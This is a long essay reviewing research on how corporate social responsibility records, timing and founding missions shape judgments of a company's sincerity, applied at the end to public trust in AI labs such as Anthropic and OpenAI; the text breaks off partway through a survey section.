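Effron and Monin found that people excused an individual's wrongdoing if the person's earlier good deeds were in a different area, but not if they were in the same one. Chen and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern for companies. In their largest experiment, a strong record reduced perceived hypocrisy both when the harm concerned a different issue (an estimated effect of −0.39 on a standardised scale) and when it concerned the same one (−0.30). The difference between these effects narrowly missed statistical significance, although a similar difference in the previous experiment was significant.

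So a record in the same area still protected the company, though somewhat less. But these harms were moderately serious and had a plausible innocent explanation. A retailer that closes a loss-making shop may still care about young workers, but that would be harder to believe if it had secretly been paying them less than the legal minimum.

In the earlier example, the firm with an early initiative starts well ahead of the firm without one, and an ordinary scandal is three times as common among opportunistic firms as among sincere ones. If both firms have a scandal, the early firm falls behind only if it contradicted its initiative by doing something that opportunistic firms with such initiatives do more than 18 times as often as sincere ones. Deliberate fraud on the issue a company campaigned about might meet that standard, but an accident would not.

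Jordan and colleagues' work on hypocrites suggests that people also resent being misled. If so, they may turn against the company sooner than this calculation implies, and a good record would hurt the company when it was both closely related to the harm and heavily advertised.

*Recency effects of CSR advertising on negative news* (Han, Davies and Grimes, 2020) describes the dilemma of a company whose advertising campaign promotes a moral position that bad news contradicts. If the company keeps running the campaign, people may remember its good deeds and judge it less harshly, or they may notice the contradiction. If it withdraws the campaign, it loses any protection the campaign might have given.

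### When the harm happens again

A company can explain a single accident as bad luck, but a second one makes that explanation less convincing and suggests a lasting problem. Klein and Dawar found that people blame a company more when they believe its problem is lasting. Crisis researchers therefore consider a new crisis more damaging to a company's reputation if the company has had similar ones before.

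The table extends the earlier example to repeated scandals. Each scandal is again three times as likely at an opportunistic firm as at a sincere one, and the scandals are independent.

| Scandals so far | Chance of sincerity with an early initiative | Chance of sincerity without one | Advantage of the early firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None considered yet | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
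| Two | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.)

After two scandals, an observer would still think the early firm more likely to be sincere than the other, but would think both are probably insincere. A good record therefore protects a company for a while, but less with each new harm. In practice the advantage could shrink faster, since people who forgave a company once may feel foolish when it causes harm again. It could shrink more slowly if the company responds to the first scandal with changes that cost it money, because those changes are new evidence about its motives.

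None of the experiments on responsible companies described here followed the same people through a series of harms. The company in Rim and Ferguson's study had one vaccine recall, and the retailer in Chen's caused one harm in each version of the story. The results show how a good record affects reactions to a first failure, and they may overstate how much protection is left by the third or fourth.

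## How investors, courts, activists and employees judge

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or consumers, and little depended on their answers. Investors, prosecutors, jurors, activists and employees also judge companies, and their judgments affect share prices, fines, protests and people's work. Researchers have studied these groups mainly through records of their decisions about real firms.

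Those records rarely show what anybody thought about a company's motives. A company known for good works may get a smaller fine because the prosecutor believes it is basically honest, or because it had better lawyers or was being fined for a smaller bribe. Only in the first case has the prosecutor credited the company with sincerity.

### Investors

Economists usually measure investors' reactions to news with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares moved with the market during an earlier, ordinary period, and then calculate how far the shares departed from that pattern around the date of the news. The departure on a given day is the abnormal return,

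*r* − (*a* + *b* × *m*),

where *r* is the share's return that day, *m* is the market's return, and *a* and *b* describe how the share normally behaves. Suppose a share normally rises and falls exactly as much as the market, so that *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If it gains 1% on a day when the market gains 3%, its abnormal return is −2%. The sum over the days around an announcement estimates what investors think the news is worth.

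In *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested Godfrey's insurance argument on share prices after negative legal events. They found an insurance-like benefit from CSR aimed at society at large, or at groups the company doesn't trade with, but none from CSR aimed at trading partners.

Discounting could explain this. A company has an obvious commercial reason to treat its customers well, so this is poor evidence of its character, while supporting a local school has a less obvious commercial benefit. But investors need not think this way themselves. They will keep a company's shares if they expect regulators and customers to be lenient, whatever they think of its managers. The share prices are therefore consistent with someone giving the company credit for sincerity, but they don't show whether investors, regulators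 or customers do so.

In *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (2015), Krüger examined 2,116 pieces of news about 745 American companies between 2001 and 2007. Analysts at KLD, a firm that rates companies on social and environmental issues, had classified 1,542 of them as bad news and 574 as good. Bad news led to an average abnormal fall in share price of 0.88% over 11 days. The median fall over 21 days was 1.11%, or about $76 million for a company of the median size in the sample. After good news, shares also fell slightly, by an average of 0.47% over 21 days, but this result was only marginally significant.

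The reaction to good news varied widely between companies. When KLD had no environmental concerns about a company on record, good environmental news led to an abnormal fall in its share price of about 2.5% over 21 days. When KLD had recorded at least one concern, similar news led to a rise of 1.1%. Krüger found gaps in the same direction for news about employees and human rights.

KLD relied heavily on press reports, so the public could generally have known about the problems it recorded. Investors therefore rewarded companies with mostly reactive initiatives and penalized those with proactive ones. Students and consumers did the reverse in the experiments on timing.

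Krüger attributes this to efficiency rather than sincerity. A heavy polluter that cleans up will probably save money in the long run. A company with no apparent pollution problem may gain little from further spending, and its managers may be using shareholders' money to build their own reputations as green leaders. Two other results support this account. Investors responded better to good news from companies with high debts and little cash, whose managers have less money to waste. An improvement also generally helped only if it addressed the company's existing problem, so treating employees better did not make up for unsafe products.

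If Krüger is right, investors have little need to ask whether managers are sincere, because a manager who overspends on rivers out of concern for them costs shareholders as much as one who overspends to win an award.

The comparison with consumers calls for caution for two reasons. First, the fall for companies without environmental problems was no longer statistically significant once Krüger adjusted for company size, so it may be confined to large firms, although the difference between the two groups remained. Second, as with the grocery sales that Nickerson and colleagues studied, the rise shows what the initiative added but not whether the company ended up ahead of a cleaner one.

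Krüger also found little sign of insurance, since companies with recorded strengths mostly lost as much on bad news as other companies. The exception was strong community relations, which softened the reaction to bad news about communities and, in one analysis, about products. That fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that only CSR aimed beyond trading partners protects a company. However, Krüger tested six areas, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

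Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found a more favourable response to good news than Krüger did. The study examined environmental news about all publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2009. Share prices rose significantly after reports of responsible behaviour and fell significantly after reports of irresponsible behaviour. The averages may differ from Krüger's because Flammer's study covered many more years and a different mix of companies. Both researchers found that investors punish irresponsible conduct, so the evidence for a penalty is firmer than the evidence for a reward.

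Good news can also raise a share price without repairing the earlier damage. Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal studied how CSR relates to firm performance. In *Corporate social responsibility*, published by Germann's university, Notre Dame, Gilroy (2016) summarizes their conclusion: CSR is good for the bottom line but "doesn't wash away a firm's sins". This is compatible with Krüger's figures, in which bad environmental news cost companies an average of 1.54% over 11 days, while good news gained companies with environmental problems 1.1% over 21 days. One clean-up would therefore typically recover only part of what one incident had cost.

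### Prosecutors

Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, chose to study prosecutors because they provide a cleaner test than investors or customers, who own the company's shares or buy its products. Consumers might favour a responsible company because they think its products are better, because they want it to give to charity on their behalf, or because one good quality makes everything else about it look better. Hong and Liskovich argue that only the last of these, which psychologists call a halo effect, could sway a prosecutor.

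Hong and Liskovich looked at enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with better CSR records paid about $2 million less in fines. Yet a company's CSR record was unrelated to the characteristics of its bribes or its cooperation with investigators, which should determine the penalty. They concluded that prosecutors were probably influenced by a halo effect rather than a conflict of interest.

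Responsible companies might still have paid less serious bribes in ways the data did not capture. Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that affects a company's responsibility rating but should have no other connection with its punishment. They used the number of pages in the legal code of the state where the company had its headquarters. With this method, they estimated that sanctions were $14.3 million (65%) lower for responsible firms, which implies a penalty of about $8 million where a comparable firm would have paid $22 million.

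The estimate is valid only if the length of a state's code affects penalties solely through CSR. If companies in states with more laws also hire better lawyers, the method would wrongly attribute their lawyers' success to CSR. The two estimates also differ so much that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Neither estimate shows what prosecutors believed. Prosecutors and companies negotiate settlements in virtually all such cases, and the terms each side will accept depend partly on what it expects to happen if talks fail. A prosecutor who expects a jury to sympathise with a well-liked company may accept a smaller fine without being impressed by the company's good works.

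### Juries

Jurors do seem to find it harder to believe the worst of a prestigious company. McDonnell and King (2018), in *Order in the Court*, analysed more than 500 jury verdicts in employment discrimination cases against large American companies. (Their accepted manuscript counts 556 verdicts, while a law firm's summary, *Are You in the Healthcare Field?* (2018), counts 519. The figures below come from the manuscript.)

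They measured two kinds of prestige using *Fortune* magazine lists. For general status, they used its survey of the most admired companies, in which executives, directors and analysts rate large firms. For reputation as an employer, they used its list of the best companies to work for, which reflects pay, benefits, staff turnover and diversity.

These trials suited the question because they have two stages. The jury first decides whether the company is liable and, if it is, then sets the damages. Compensatory damages cover the employee's losses, which leaves jurors little discretion. Jurors have much more freedom over whether to award punitive damages, which punish the company, and how large to make them.

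Companies one standard deviation above the average in status were about 10% less likely to be found liable than companies one standard deviation below it. Reputation as an employer made no detectable difference to liability. But once a jury had found against a company, higher status and a better reputation both made the punishment heavier. The table shows the statistical model's predicted punitive damages.

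| Type of prestige | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| General status | $1.32 million | $3.10 million |
| Reputation as an employer | $1.28 million | $3.56 million |

McDonnell and King attribute both effects to expectations. While the facts are in doubt, jurors interpret the evidence to fit their good opinion of the company. After a verdict against the company, they feel betrayed and punish it for falling short of the standard they expected. A reputation as a good employer may not help at the liability stage because few jurors know about it, but the employee's lawyers have a strong reason to mention it at the penalty stage.

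The same pattern could arise without jurors feeling betrayed. If jurors need stronger evidence to find against an admired company, the admired companies that lose will tend to be those that behaved worst, and jurors would award larger damages for that reason. McDonnell and King adjusted for this kind of selection, and for company size, profits, compensatory damages and the number of employees suing. None of these fully measures how bad the conduct was, so worse conduct could still explain part of the difference.

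Their figures for punitive damages seem to contradict their conclusion that the courts dramatically favour prestigious companies. A high-status company is slightly less likely to lose, but it pays more than twice as much in punitive damages if it does. Across all cases, wins included, its average punitive bill is about twice that of a low-status company. Its advantage is that it is less likely to be found liable, and so less likely to face compensatory damages and bad publicity.

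Executives can admire a company for its profits, so general status differs from a record of responsibility. The employer list is closer to CSR and concerns the same issue as the offence. Companies high on that list had no visible protection from being found liable, and they paid nearly three times as much when they lost.

This seems to conflict with Godfrey's theory, in which a good record is evidence against a guilty mind and should reduce punishment. But a jury that finds discrimination has already decided that the company treated someone badly because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. The jury therefore has less doubt about the company's motive that a good record could resolve. Bribery settlements deal with guilt and punishment together, so some of the leniency there may reflect doubts about guilt that a jury would have settled before considering punishment.

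Court records don't show how jurors explained a company's behaviour, but McDonnell and King cite two relevant studies. In a 1999 experiment by Campbell, people were more likely to infer a good motive for a price increase, and to think it fair, if the company had a good reputation. The reputable company got the benefit of the doubt because people interpreted the same ambiguous act more kindly. Fragale and colleagues reported in 2009 that people thought high-status wrongdoers had acted more intentionally than low-status ones and therefore deserved harsher punishment. Together, the studies suggest that prestige can lead people to see better motives in an ambiguous act but worse motives in a clear wrong.

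It isn't clear how long a company keeps its prestige if juries repeatedly find it liable. In Ayshford's *How Prestige Can Benefit Companies in Court*, King said researchers had not yet measured the effect on a company's status.

### Activists

Unlike jurors, activists choose which companies to target. McDonnell and King describe a 2015 study in which they found that activists were more likely to target companies with strong reputations when those companies fell short of expected standards.

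Activists have good tactical reasons to target admired companies. A campaign group has a limited budget, and a story about an admired company attracts more press coverage than one about a company that is already unpopular. The admired company also has more goodwill to lose, and it may have published the promise that the group wants to quote. The choice of target is therefore weak evidence about whether activists think the company is sincere. They might even prefer a sincere company, because its managers are more likely to give in.

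Some investors also use episodes of corporate hypocrisy to press companies for greater accountability, according to 2020 research by Clune and O'Dwyer cited in *The Procession Goes Inside* (Murcia, del Rio and Annosi, 2025). Politicians tend to do the opposite of activists. A 2016 study cited by McDonnell and King found that politicians were less likely to cut ties with an accused company if it had high status.

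Attention from activists can make a promise harmful to the company that makes it. In the earlier example, a careful company with a 10% chance of exposure gained 0.7 points on average from a promise. If the promise itself drew enough scrutiny to raise that chance to 40%, the company would lose 0.2 points on average. Scrutiny can therefore discourage companies from making promises, but it also makes any promises they still make better evidence of sincerity.

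### Employees

Unlike investors and jurors, employees have answered researchers' questions about motives directly. *When corporate social responsibility (CSR) increases performance* (Story and Neves, 2015) summarises two studies by Vlachos and colleagues. In 2010 they studied a company's sales staff, using categories of motive that Ellen, Webb and Mohr had developed for consumers. Beliefs about values-driven and stakeholder-driven motives affected how much the salespeople trusted their employer, and trust affected whether they intended to stay and spoke well of the company. In 2013 Vlachos and colleagues found that the motives employees attributed to their company also affected job satisfaction, and that these attributions depended partly on how charismatic their leaders were. This suggests that staff judge a programme partly by the person promoting it.

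Story and Neves then tested whether such beliefs affect how well people work. They surveyed 229 employees and their supervisors at 17 organisations in Portugal with well-regarded CSR programmes. Employees rated each of six statements about their employer's CSR twice, once for how far the practice aimed to do good and once for how far the organisation benefited from it. Supervisors rated the employees' performance.

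Neither believing the programme was sincere nor believing it was useful to the organisation predicted employees' performance by itself. Employees who thought the programme more sincere performed better only if they also thought it was useful. The effect was small, with the combination of the two beliefs explaining 3% of the variation in how well employees did their assigned work and 3% of the variation in how much they did beyond it. Supervisors gave almost the same scores for both kinds of work, so these are close to being a single result. The survey also can't show that employees' beliefs caused their performance.

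These employees seem to have wanted a strategic motive, which consumers merely tolerate. Story and Neves suggest that staff who see generosity as the only motive may worry that money spent on outsiders could have secured their own jobs and promotions. They cite a 2010 study by Lin and colleagues in which a company's voluntary good works were associated with less helpfulness and courtesy among its employees.

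Employees can also see contradictions that outsiders miss. Murcia and colleagues review research showing that employees who see their company as hypocritical tend to trust it less, be less satisfied with their jobs, withdraw from CSR programmes and be more inclined to leave. Other employees keep quiet, and some mislead outsiders to protect the company's reputation.

Murcia and colleagues interviewed staff at a regional branch of a multinational consulting firm in early 2020. The firm promoted ethics and social responsibility at every step of its work but had put its CSR specialists in a separate unit. Some employees ignored the mismatch, some said responsibility lay with people outside the firm, and some told themselves the firm's work would do good in the long run.

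Interviews of this kind show how people reason but not how common each response is. Still, they are a reason not to treat employees' loyalty as proof of a company's sincerity. Employees know more than the public, but they may be tempted to explain away contradictions to protect their jobs and their good opinion of themselves.

### Why the same record gets different treatment

The table compares what each audience knows, what it risks and what it has to decide.

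| Audience | Main information | What it risks by judging badly | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | News and company accounts | Their own money | What the shares are worth |
| Prosecutors | Investigation files | A failed case or too small a penalty | Terms that cover guilt and punishment together |
| Jurors | Evidence from both sides | Nothing of their own | Liability, then damages |
| Activists | Research and press reports | Funds and credibility | Which company to target |
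| Employees | Daily experience | Pay, prospects and self-respect | How hard to work, and whether to speak up or leave |

Sincerity matters most to people who depend on how a company will behave when nobody is watching. An employee who turns down other jobs relies on the employer's future conduct, and so on whether it means what it says. An investor can sell the shares tomorrow, and has reason to care about sincerity only if it affects profits.

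People who know more about a company can also have more reason to resist bad news about it. Jurors know little about a company before the trial, so they may rely on a general impression, but they lose nothing by changing their minds. Employees know enough not to need such an impression, but they may be slower to act on bad news because admitting it would make them ask why they stay.

A good record is more useful for deciding whether a company did something than for deciding what it deserves. If the facts are unclear, people can reasonably think that a company with a long history of treating its staff well is less likely to have discriminated. Once they know that it did, they may have reason to be lenient if its history makes the discrimination look like an isolated lapse, or severe if the history looks like a false front. The discrimination verdicts suggest that jurors lean towards severity,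 but they can't show whether the jurors had changed their minds about the company's motives. Researchers could test this in a mock trial by giving people the same case against companies with different records and asking them, before and after the verdict, why they thought the company acted as it did.

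## Whether a founding mission works like an early initiative

The experiments on timing compared single initiatives by ordinary companies. Home Depot would sell the same timber and tools if it stopped supporting Habitat for Humanity. At a mission-founded lab, responsibility is the stated reason the company exists, so observers have to judge the company's purpose rather than a single initiative.

### What is different about a founding mission

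Becker-Olsen and Hill found that people preferred initiatives that suited a company's products. AI safety closely fits an AI safety company's business, and the company's reason for caring about it is obvious.

A new company's mission can't be a response to its own scandals, but this doesn't set it apart from other new companies, which also have clean records.

Unlike an initiative, which covers one programme, a founding mission covers nearly everything the company does later. If each major decision has a 2% chance of visibly contradicting the mission, independently of the others, the chance of at least one contradiction is above one in three after 21 decisions. In the earlier example, where exposure did twice as much harm as a clean record did good, a promise stopped being worth making once the chance of exposure reached one in three.

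A broad mission is therefore riskier to adopt than a narrow one, and better evidence of sincerity, provided the wording is clear enough for people to recognise a breach. OpenAI's original goal of benefiting "humanity as a whole" is so general that few decisions would plainly contradict it.

The mission is also part of what the company sells. If customers choose a lab because they think its models are safe, the lab has a commercial reason for every precaution it announces.

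### Brands built on responsibility

In a 2007 study, Shuili Du, C. B. Bhattacharya and Sankar Sen surveyed American consumers about three yogurt brands. Stonyfield Farm had made social responsibility central to its identity, while Dannon and Yoplait supported causes alongside their ordinary marketing. Consumers knew more about Stonyfield's efforts and were more likely to attribute them to genuine concern. Favourable beliefs about a brand's responsibility were also more strongly linked to loyalty and recommendations for Stonyfield than for the other two brands.

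Srinaruewan, Binney and Higgins (2015), in *Consumer reactions to corporate social responsibility (CSR) in Thailand*, made a similar comparison among 184 mobile phone customers in Bangkok. The brand that emphasised responsibility again did better on awareness, perceived motives and beliefs about its conduct. Customers who thought better of the brand's conduct also identified with it more strongly and recommended it more, but they were not more loyal.

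Both studies were surveys, so the brands' customers may have differed from the start. People who pay extra for organic yogurt probably cared about farming before they found the brand. Eco-Business' *It ain't easy selling green* describes shopping research in which parents who wanted Pampers bought the regular version, while people determined to buy green products chose specialist brands such as Seventh Generation. A brand with a mission may mostly attract people who already share that mission, as Gioino suspects of Anthropic's admirers.

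The yogurt and phone surveys also concern how a brand presents itself, and a company can rebuild its image around responsibility long after its founding or stop mentioning the cause it was founded for. None of the research described here includes a direct test, which would present two companies with the same conduct and vary only whether the founders started with the cause or their successors adopted it.

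Sani-Elia, Perez and Grinstein (2023), in *Born to Be Sustainable*, studied the related question of whether a luxury brand should design a product to be sustainable from the beginning or convert an existing one. A preference for either kind of product would be weak evidence about founding missions, because even a century-old fashion house can launch a handbag that is sustainable from the beginning.

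The case that founders' motives matter is stronger. When people learn why a founder started a company, they use this to judge whether its brand is authentic, which affects how good they expect its products to be. But they have to believe the founder's story first, and most founders tell it themselves.

Kelley's work on attribution also suggests why people might trust a commitment that covers a whole company. Observers more readily attribute an act to the actor's character if few others do the same and the actor does it in many situations and over time. *Leveling up on labels* (Boe-Lillegraven and Demmers, 2025) applied this reasoning to environmental labels that describe a whole firm instead of a single product. In two experiments, people chose between shampoos and sunscreens with different labels. Firm-level labels worked alongside product labels and sometimes in place of them, although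 not all of the researchers' predictions about them held.

A founding mission can meet Kelley's first two conditions immediately, since it may be unusual and it applies to everything the company does. It can't meet the third until the company has existed for some time.

### When a company with a mission makes money

*To profit or not to profit* (Lee, Bolton and Winterich, 2017) reports seven studies on for-profit ventures with a social mission. When that mission was prominent, people took profit as a sign of greed. *A big hurdle do-good companies face*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, describes some of these studies. In one, people asked to support a literacy organisation gave 40% less if they believed it was a for-profit venture rather than a non-profit. In another, people received money to buy a notepad, and nearly two in three bought it from a non-profit rather than a for-profit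 venture. But most chose the for-profit venture when they learned that the non-profit was known for excessive spending.

The researchers argue that a prominent mission makes people expect all the money to go to the cause, so any profit looks like money withheld from it. They count public benefit corporations as for-profit social ventures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, moved its business into one in 2025.

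These results show that a for-profit company with a mission can fare worse than a non-profit. They don't show that it would fare worse than an ordinary company, the relevant comparison for a lab competing with Microsoft or Meta. Donations are also an awkward test, because a donor may sensibly worry that part of the gift will go to the owners.

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) makes the stronger claim that people can judge self-interested good deeds more harshly than self-interest alone. Alcala and colleagues' study of the department-store owner repeated one of its experiments. In the paper's first experiment, people read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace only to win her affection. They rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop. A separate group who read both stories rated the two men about equally,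 which suggests that people partly recognise the inconsistency when they see the two cases together.

In another experiment, 93 adults imagined hiring a fundraiser. One candidate charged a flat $10,000, and the other took 5% of the proceeds but might raise more. Those who imagined running a charity were willing to give up an average of about $173,000 in extra funds to avoid the candidate who took a percentage, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation that needed investment.

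The experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of a company's mission used a real programme, in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight HIV/AIDS and malaria. The 206 adults in the study each read one of four descriptions of the company. The ratings are out of 9, and the liking score includes trust and willingness to buy.

| What participants read | Liking | Morality |
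|---|---|---|
| General information about Gap | 5.74 | 5.86 |
| Also that half the profits go to charity | 5.91 | 7.12 |
| Also that Gap keeps the other half | 5.16 | 5.93 |
| Also that Gap did not have to give anything | 5.83 | 6.91 |

One sentence about profit removed almost all the moral credit Gap got for the donations, but it did not make Gap seem less moral than if the programme had never been mentioned. People liked Gap 0.58 points less than when the programme was not mentioned, but this difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The experiment shows that profit can cancel a real company's credit for a good cause, but it is only weak evidence that the company ends up worse off.

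The last row suggests that a mission-founded lab's reputation might depend on what people compare it with. Its revenue will count against it if they compare it with an ideal lab that seeks no profit. Revenue matters less when the comparison is a lab that never promised anything, and the mission may still earn credit.

Profit may also change what people believe about the product. Chakravarti and Basso (2020), in *An intentional profit-generating strategy can be detrimental to a sustainable organisation*, described an environmentally sustainable company whose new dishwashing soap was more profitable than competing brands. Some participants read that the company had intended the extra profit, and others that it was unintended. The first group rated the soap as less eco-friendly (5.68 against 6.73 out of 9) and were less likely to buy it. They suspected that the company had diverted resources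 from making the soap greener.

The experiment was small, with 71 people in the final analysis, but a safety-minded lab could easily face the suspicion it describes. Engineers who work on a popular product aren't working on safety, and the public rarely knows how a lab divides its staff.

### Admitting the business motive

A company with a mission might avoid some of this suspicion by admitting that the mission is good for business. *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes a 2003 study in which Forehand and Grier tested this with 160 students. The students read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. The software company paid its employees to teach people computer skills. In one version it mentioned only helping society, and in another it also said it hoped to expand the market for its software.

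When the commercial benefit was obvious, companies that kept quiet about it scored lower on qualities such as sincerity and trustworthiness, while companies that admitted it were not harmed. Among students who hadn't noticed the benefit, however, the companies that admitted it did worse. Candour helps with an audience that is already suspicious but may create suspicion in one that isn't. A lab's business customers know that safety helps it win sales, because safety is one of their reasons for buying, but members of the public may not have thought about it.

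*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) offers an explanation of why disclosure works. People reserve praise, trust and status for those who sacrifice something to do good, and they penalize anyone who seems to claim these rewards without a sacrifice, as they would a cheat. Someone who openly admits a selfish reason avoids the penalty by claiming less.

In one of the six experiments, 601 adults rated the morality of a resort owner. When he cleaned up a beach because tourists demanded it, they gave him 6.53 out of 9 if he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 if he kept quiet about it. They gave him 7.15 if he had instead renovated the resort's kitchen and pool, which helped nobody else. Keeping quiet about the clean-up earned the owner a higher rating than advertising it, but a company founded on a mission can hardly keep quiet about that mission.

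Another experiment described something more like a young company with a mission. The owner of a small drug firm expected to earn $7 million from a new medicine and planned to give the medicine free to poor people in developing countries. The 1,195 participants rated her morality after reading how she had asked investors for a loan.

| What the owner planned and told investors | Morality (out of 9) |
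|---|---|
| Free medicine for the poor, with her profits left out | 6.32 |
| Free medicine for the poor, with her profits disclosed | 7.99 |
| A profitable medicine, with no plan to give it away | 7.45 |

Participants judged the owner who disclosed her profits more favorably than the one with no charitable plan, so they rewarded a mission that was also good business. They judged the owner who hid her profits much less favorably than either. Participants knew about the profits even when the investors did not, but outside an experiment, people would have to discover the omission before they could hold it against her.

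Hafenbrädl also tested trust with real money. Each of 1,522 people had 30 cents and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Before choosing how much to send, some senders learned how the partner had responded to a chance to give a bonus to charity. The table shows how this information changed the average amount they sent.

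| What senders learned about the partner | Change in cents sent |
|---|---|
| Nothing about donations | +1.11 |
| Donated straight away | +0.93 |
| Donated only when paid to, and admitted the payment | −2.55 |
| Refused to donate | −4.63 |
| Donated only when paid to, and left the payment out | −5.61 |

Admitting the payment removed about half the penalty, but senders still trusted these partners less than partners they knew nothing about. Even partners who donated straight away earned no extra trust. Hafenbrädl suggests this was because everyone knew about the trust game beforehand, so a donation could have been a way to attract money. An AI lab is in a similar position if people think it knew from the start that a reputation for safety would be profitable.

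### What an outside check adds

B Lab, a non-profit, awards B Corporation (B Corp) certification to companies that meet its social and environmental standards, so an outside party vouches for their missions. Marschlich and Hurtado (2025), in *The effect of third-party certifications on corporate social responsibility communication authenticity*, tested the certification's effect on 184 people, using an invented sportswear brand, Actively. Everyone read the same text about Actively's mission and values, but only about half learned that the company was certified.

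People who knew the company's mission had an outside check behind it were less sceptical of the company's responsibility, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, than people who had only the company's word. They also rated the same mission text about half a point higher for authenticity and 0.6 points higher for credibility.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary life, because all the participants had just read an explanation of B Lab and its certification. B Lab's *20 Years In* reports that only 40% of consumers in the United States and Canada knew of it in late 2025. Aarts's *Does B Corp Certification Motivate Customers* reports that the seal can persuade people to buy but doesn't always do so. Relying on the seal also means trusting the certifier rather than the company, and Aarts reports that the soap maker Dr. Bronner's has accused the programme of lax standards.

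Companies that took up social responsibility late can also earn certification, so the result supports outside checks for any company with a mission. It doesn't show that people prefer companies founded with one.

### The earliest commitment or the cheapest

The case for extra credit is that a founding mission comes as early as any initiative can, before the company has critics of its own to pressure it. The mission is also harder to abandon, because staff who joined for it may protest or leave if the company drops it, and founders can write it into the company's legal purpose. If opportunistic founders seldom choose such a mission, it should raise an observer's confidence in the company's sincerity at least as much as the early initiative did in the worked example, from 0.30 to 0.56.

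One argument against treating a founding mission like an early initiative is that companies may sacrifice least when they make promises at their founding. A new company has no popular product to withdraw and no shareholders who are used to rising profits, yet it badly needs staff, capital and attention. Anthropic called itself a safety company when it announced its first investment. The description may have been sincere, but an insincere founder would also have had a reason to use it. In the version of the example where early claims were profitable, the observer's confidence rose only to 0.34.

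Which figure is more accurate depends on what the mission requires immediately. An organic yogurt maker has to pay more for milk from its first day, before anyone has heard of the brand. A lab that promises to hold back a dangerous model gives up nothing until it has one. The evidence from Stonyfield's customers may therefore overstate the credit a new lab deserves, even if it correctly predicts how people react.

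Some founding choices do require an early sacrifice. By starting as a non-profit, OpenAI gave up the usual ways of rewarding investors. How strongly that choice signaled sincerity depended on how hard it would be to reverse, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. An observer who gave OpenAI full credit in 2015 would have had to reconsider, but wouldn't necessarily have had to conclude that the founders had been insincere, since people can sincerely adopt a plan and later find they can't pay for it.

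The same standard applies to Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and any other lab with a safety mission. These labs earn credit for sacrifices they make after founding, but a lab founded without such a mission would earn about as much for the same sacrifices.

### Why safety is harder to judge than charity

Most of this evidence concerns problems the organization didn't cause, such as a charity feeding hungry people or a clothing company fighting malaria. An AI lab that builds powerful models in order to make them safe adds to the hazard it was founded to reduce. Its safety work is corrective in Nickerson and colleagues' terms, because it addresses harm from the company's own business. But the lab differs from a bottled-water brand that cuts its plastic, because such a brand usually wasn't founded to solve the plastic problem.

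Founders can answer that others would build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful developer is better than whoever would take its place. This may be right, but it depends on what rivals would have done if the lab had never existed, which nobody can observe. Someone who mainly wanted to own a valuable AI company could give the same answer.

The results of safety work are also hard to check. Marschlich and Hurtado note that people can hardly tell whether ordinary claims about responsibility are true, but an auditor can at least count meals served or money donated. Success in safety largely means avoiding accidents, and a careless lab can do that for years by luck.

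Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. An observer who starts with 0.30 confidence that a lab is careful should raise it only to about 0.35 after five years without an accident, but lower it to about 0.08 if there is at least one. A lab therefore gains credit slowly from a good safety record and can lose it all at once, whereas each donation adds to a record of charitable giving.

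Outside testing could shorten the wait, as certification did for the fictional sportswear brand. An evaluator with access to a lab's models can look for dangerous behaviour before it causes an accident. The findings will be most useful if the lab can't choose which ones to publish. But they would be evidence about how safe the models are, and a lab with no founding mission could get the same results.

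## What surveys show about trust in AI labs

By 2026, several surveys had asked Americans about Anthropic and OpenAI by name, and the results seem to conflict. Anthropic came 15th in a national ranking of corporate reputations, far above OpenAI. But in a poll of young adults, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, scored below OpenAI's Sam Altman.

### What extra credit would look like

Most polls ask only whether people trust a company. If a founding mission earns extra benefit of the doubt, these polls should show more trust in mission-founded labs among people who know about the mission. The clearest test would be to give all respondents the same description of an ambiguous act, such as delaying a new model, but name a different lab to each group and ask why the lab did it.

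The following figures for a mission-founded lab and an ordinary rival are invented. Among people who know why the founders started the lab, 45% trust it and 35% trust the rival. Among people who know both companies but not the mission, 33% trust the lab and 35% trust the rival. The lab leads by 10 points in the first group and trails by 2 in the second, so knowing the mission is associated with 10 − (−2) = 12 points of extra trust relative to the rival.

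Comparing the lab with a rival accounts for people's general attitudes toward AI companies, and comparing people who know about the lab's mission with those who don't accounts for anything else that makes one company more popular, such as a better product. But people who know about the mission probably also read more about AI, and they may have preferred the lab for other reasons.

The extra trust should also appear among people who don't use the lab's products. Someone who trusts Claude, Anthropic's assistant, after a year of good answers is relying on experience, and might trust another company's assistant for the same reason.

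Google, Microsoft and Meta are better comparisons for Anthropic than OpenAI is, because OpenAI also began with a safety mission. None of the polls described here measured what people knew about a lab's founding.

### Four results from three surveys

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which Axios (2026) published in May, ranks the reputations of the companies most on Americans' minds. People rated only companies they knew.

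*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works at Profound, a marketing technology company, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

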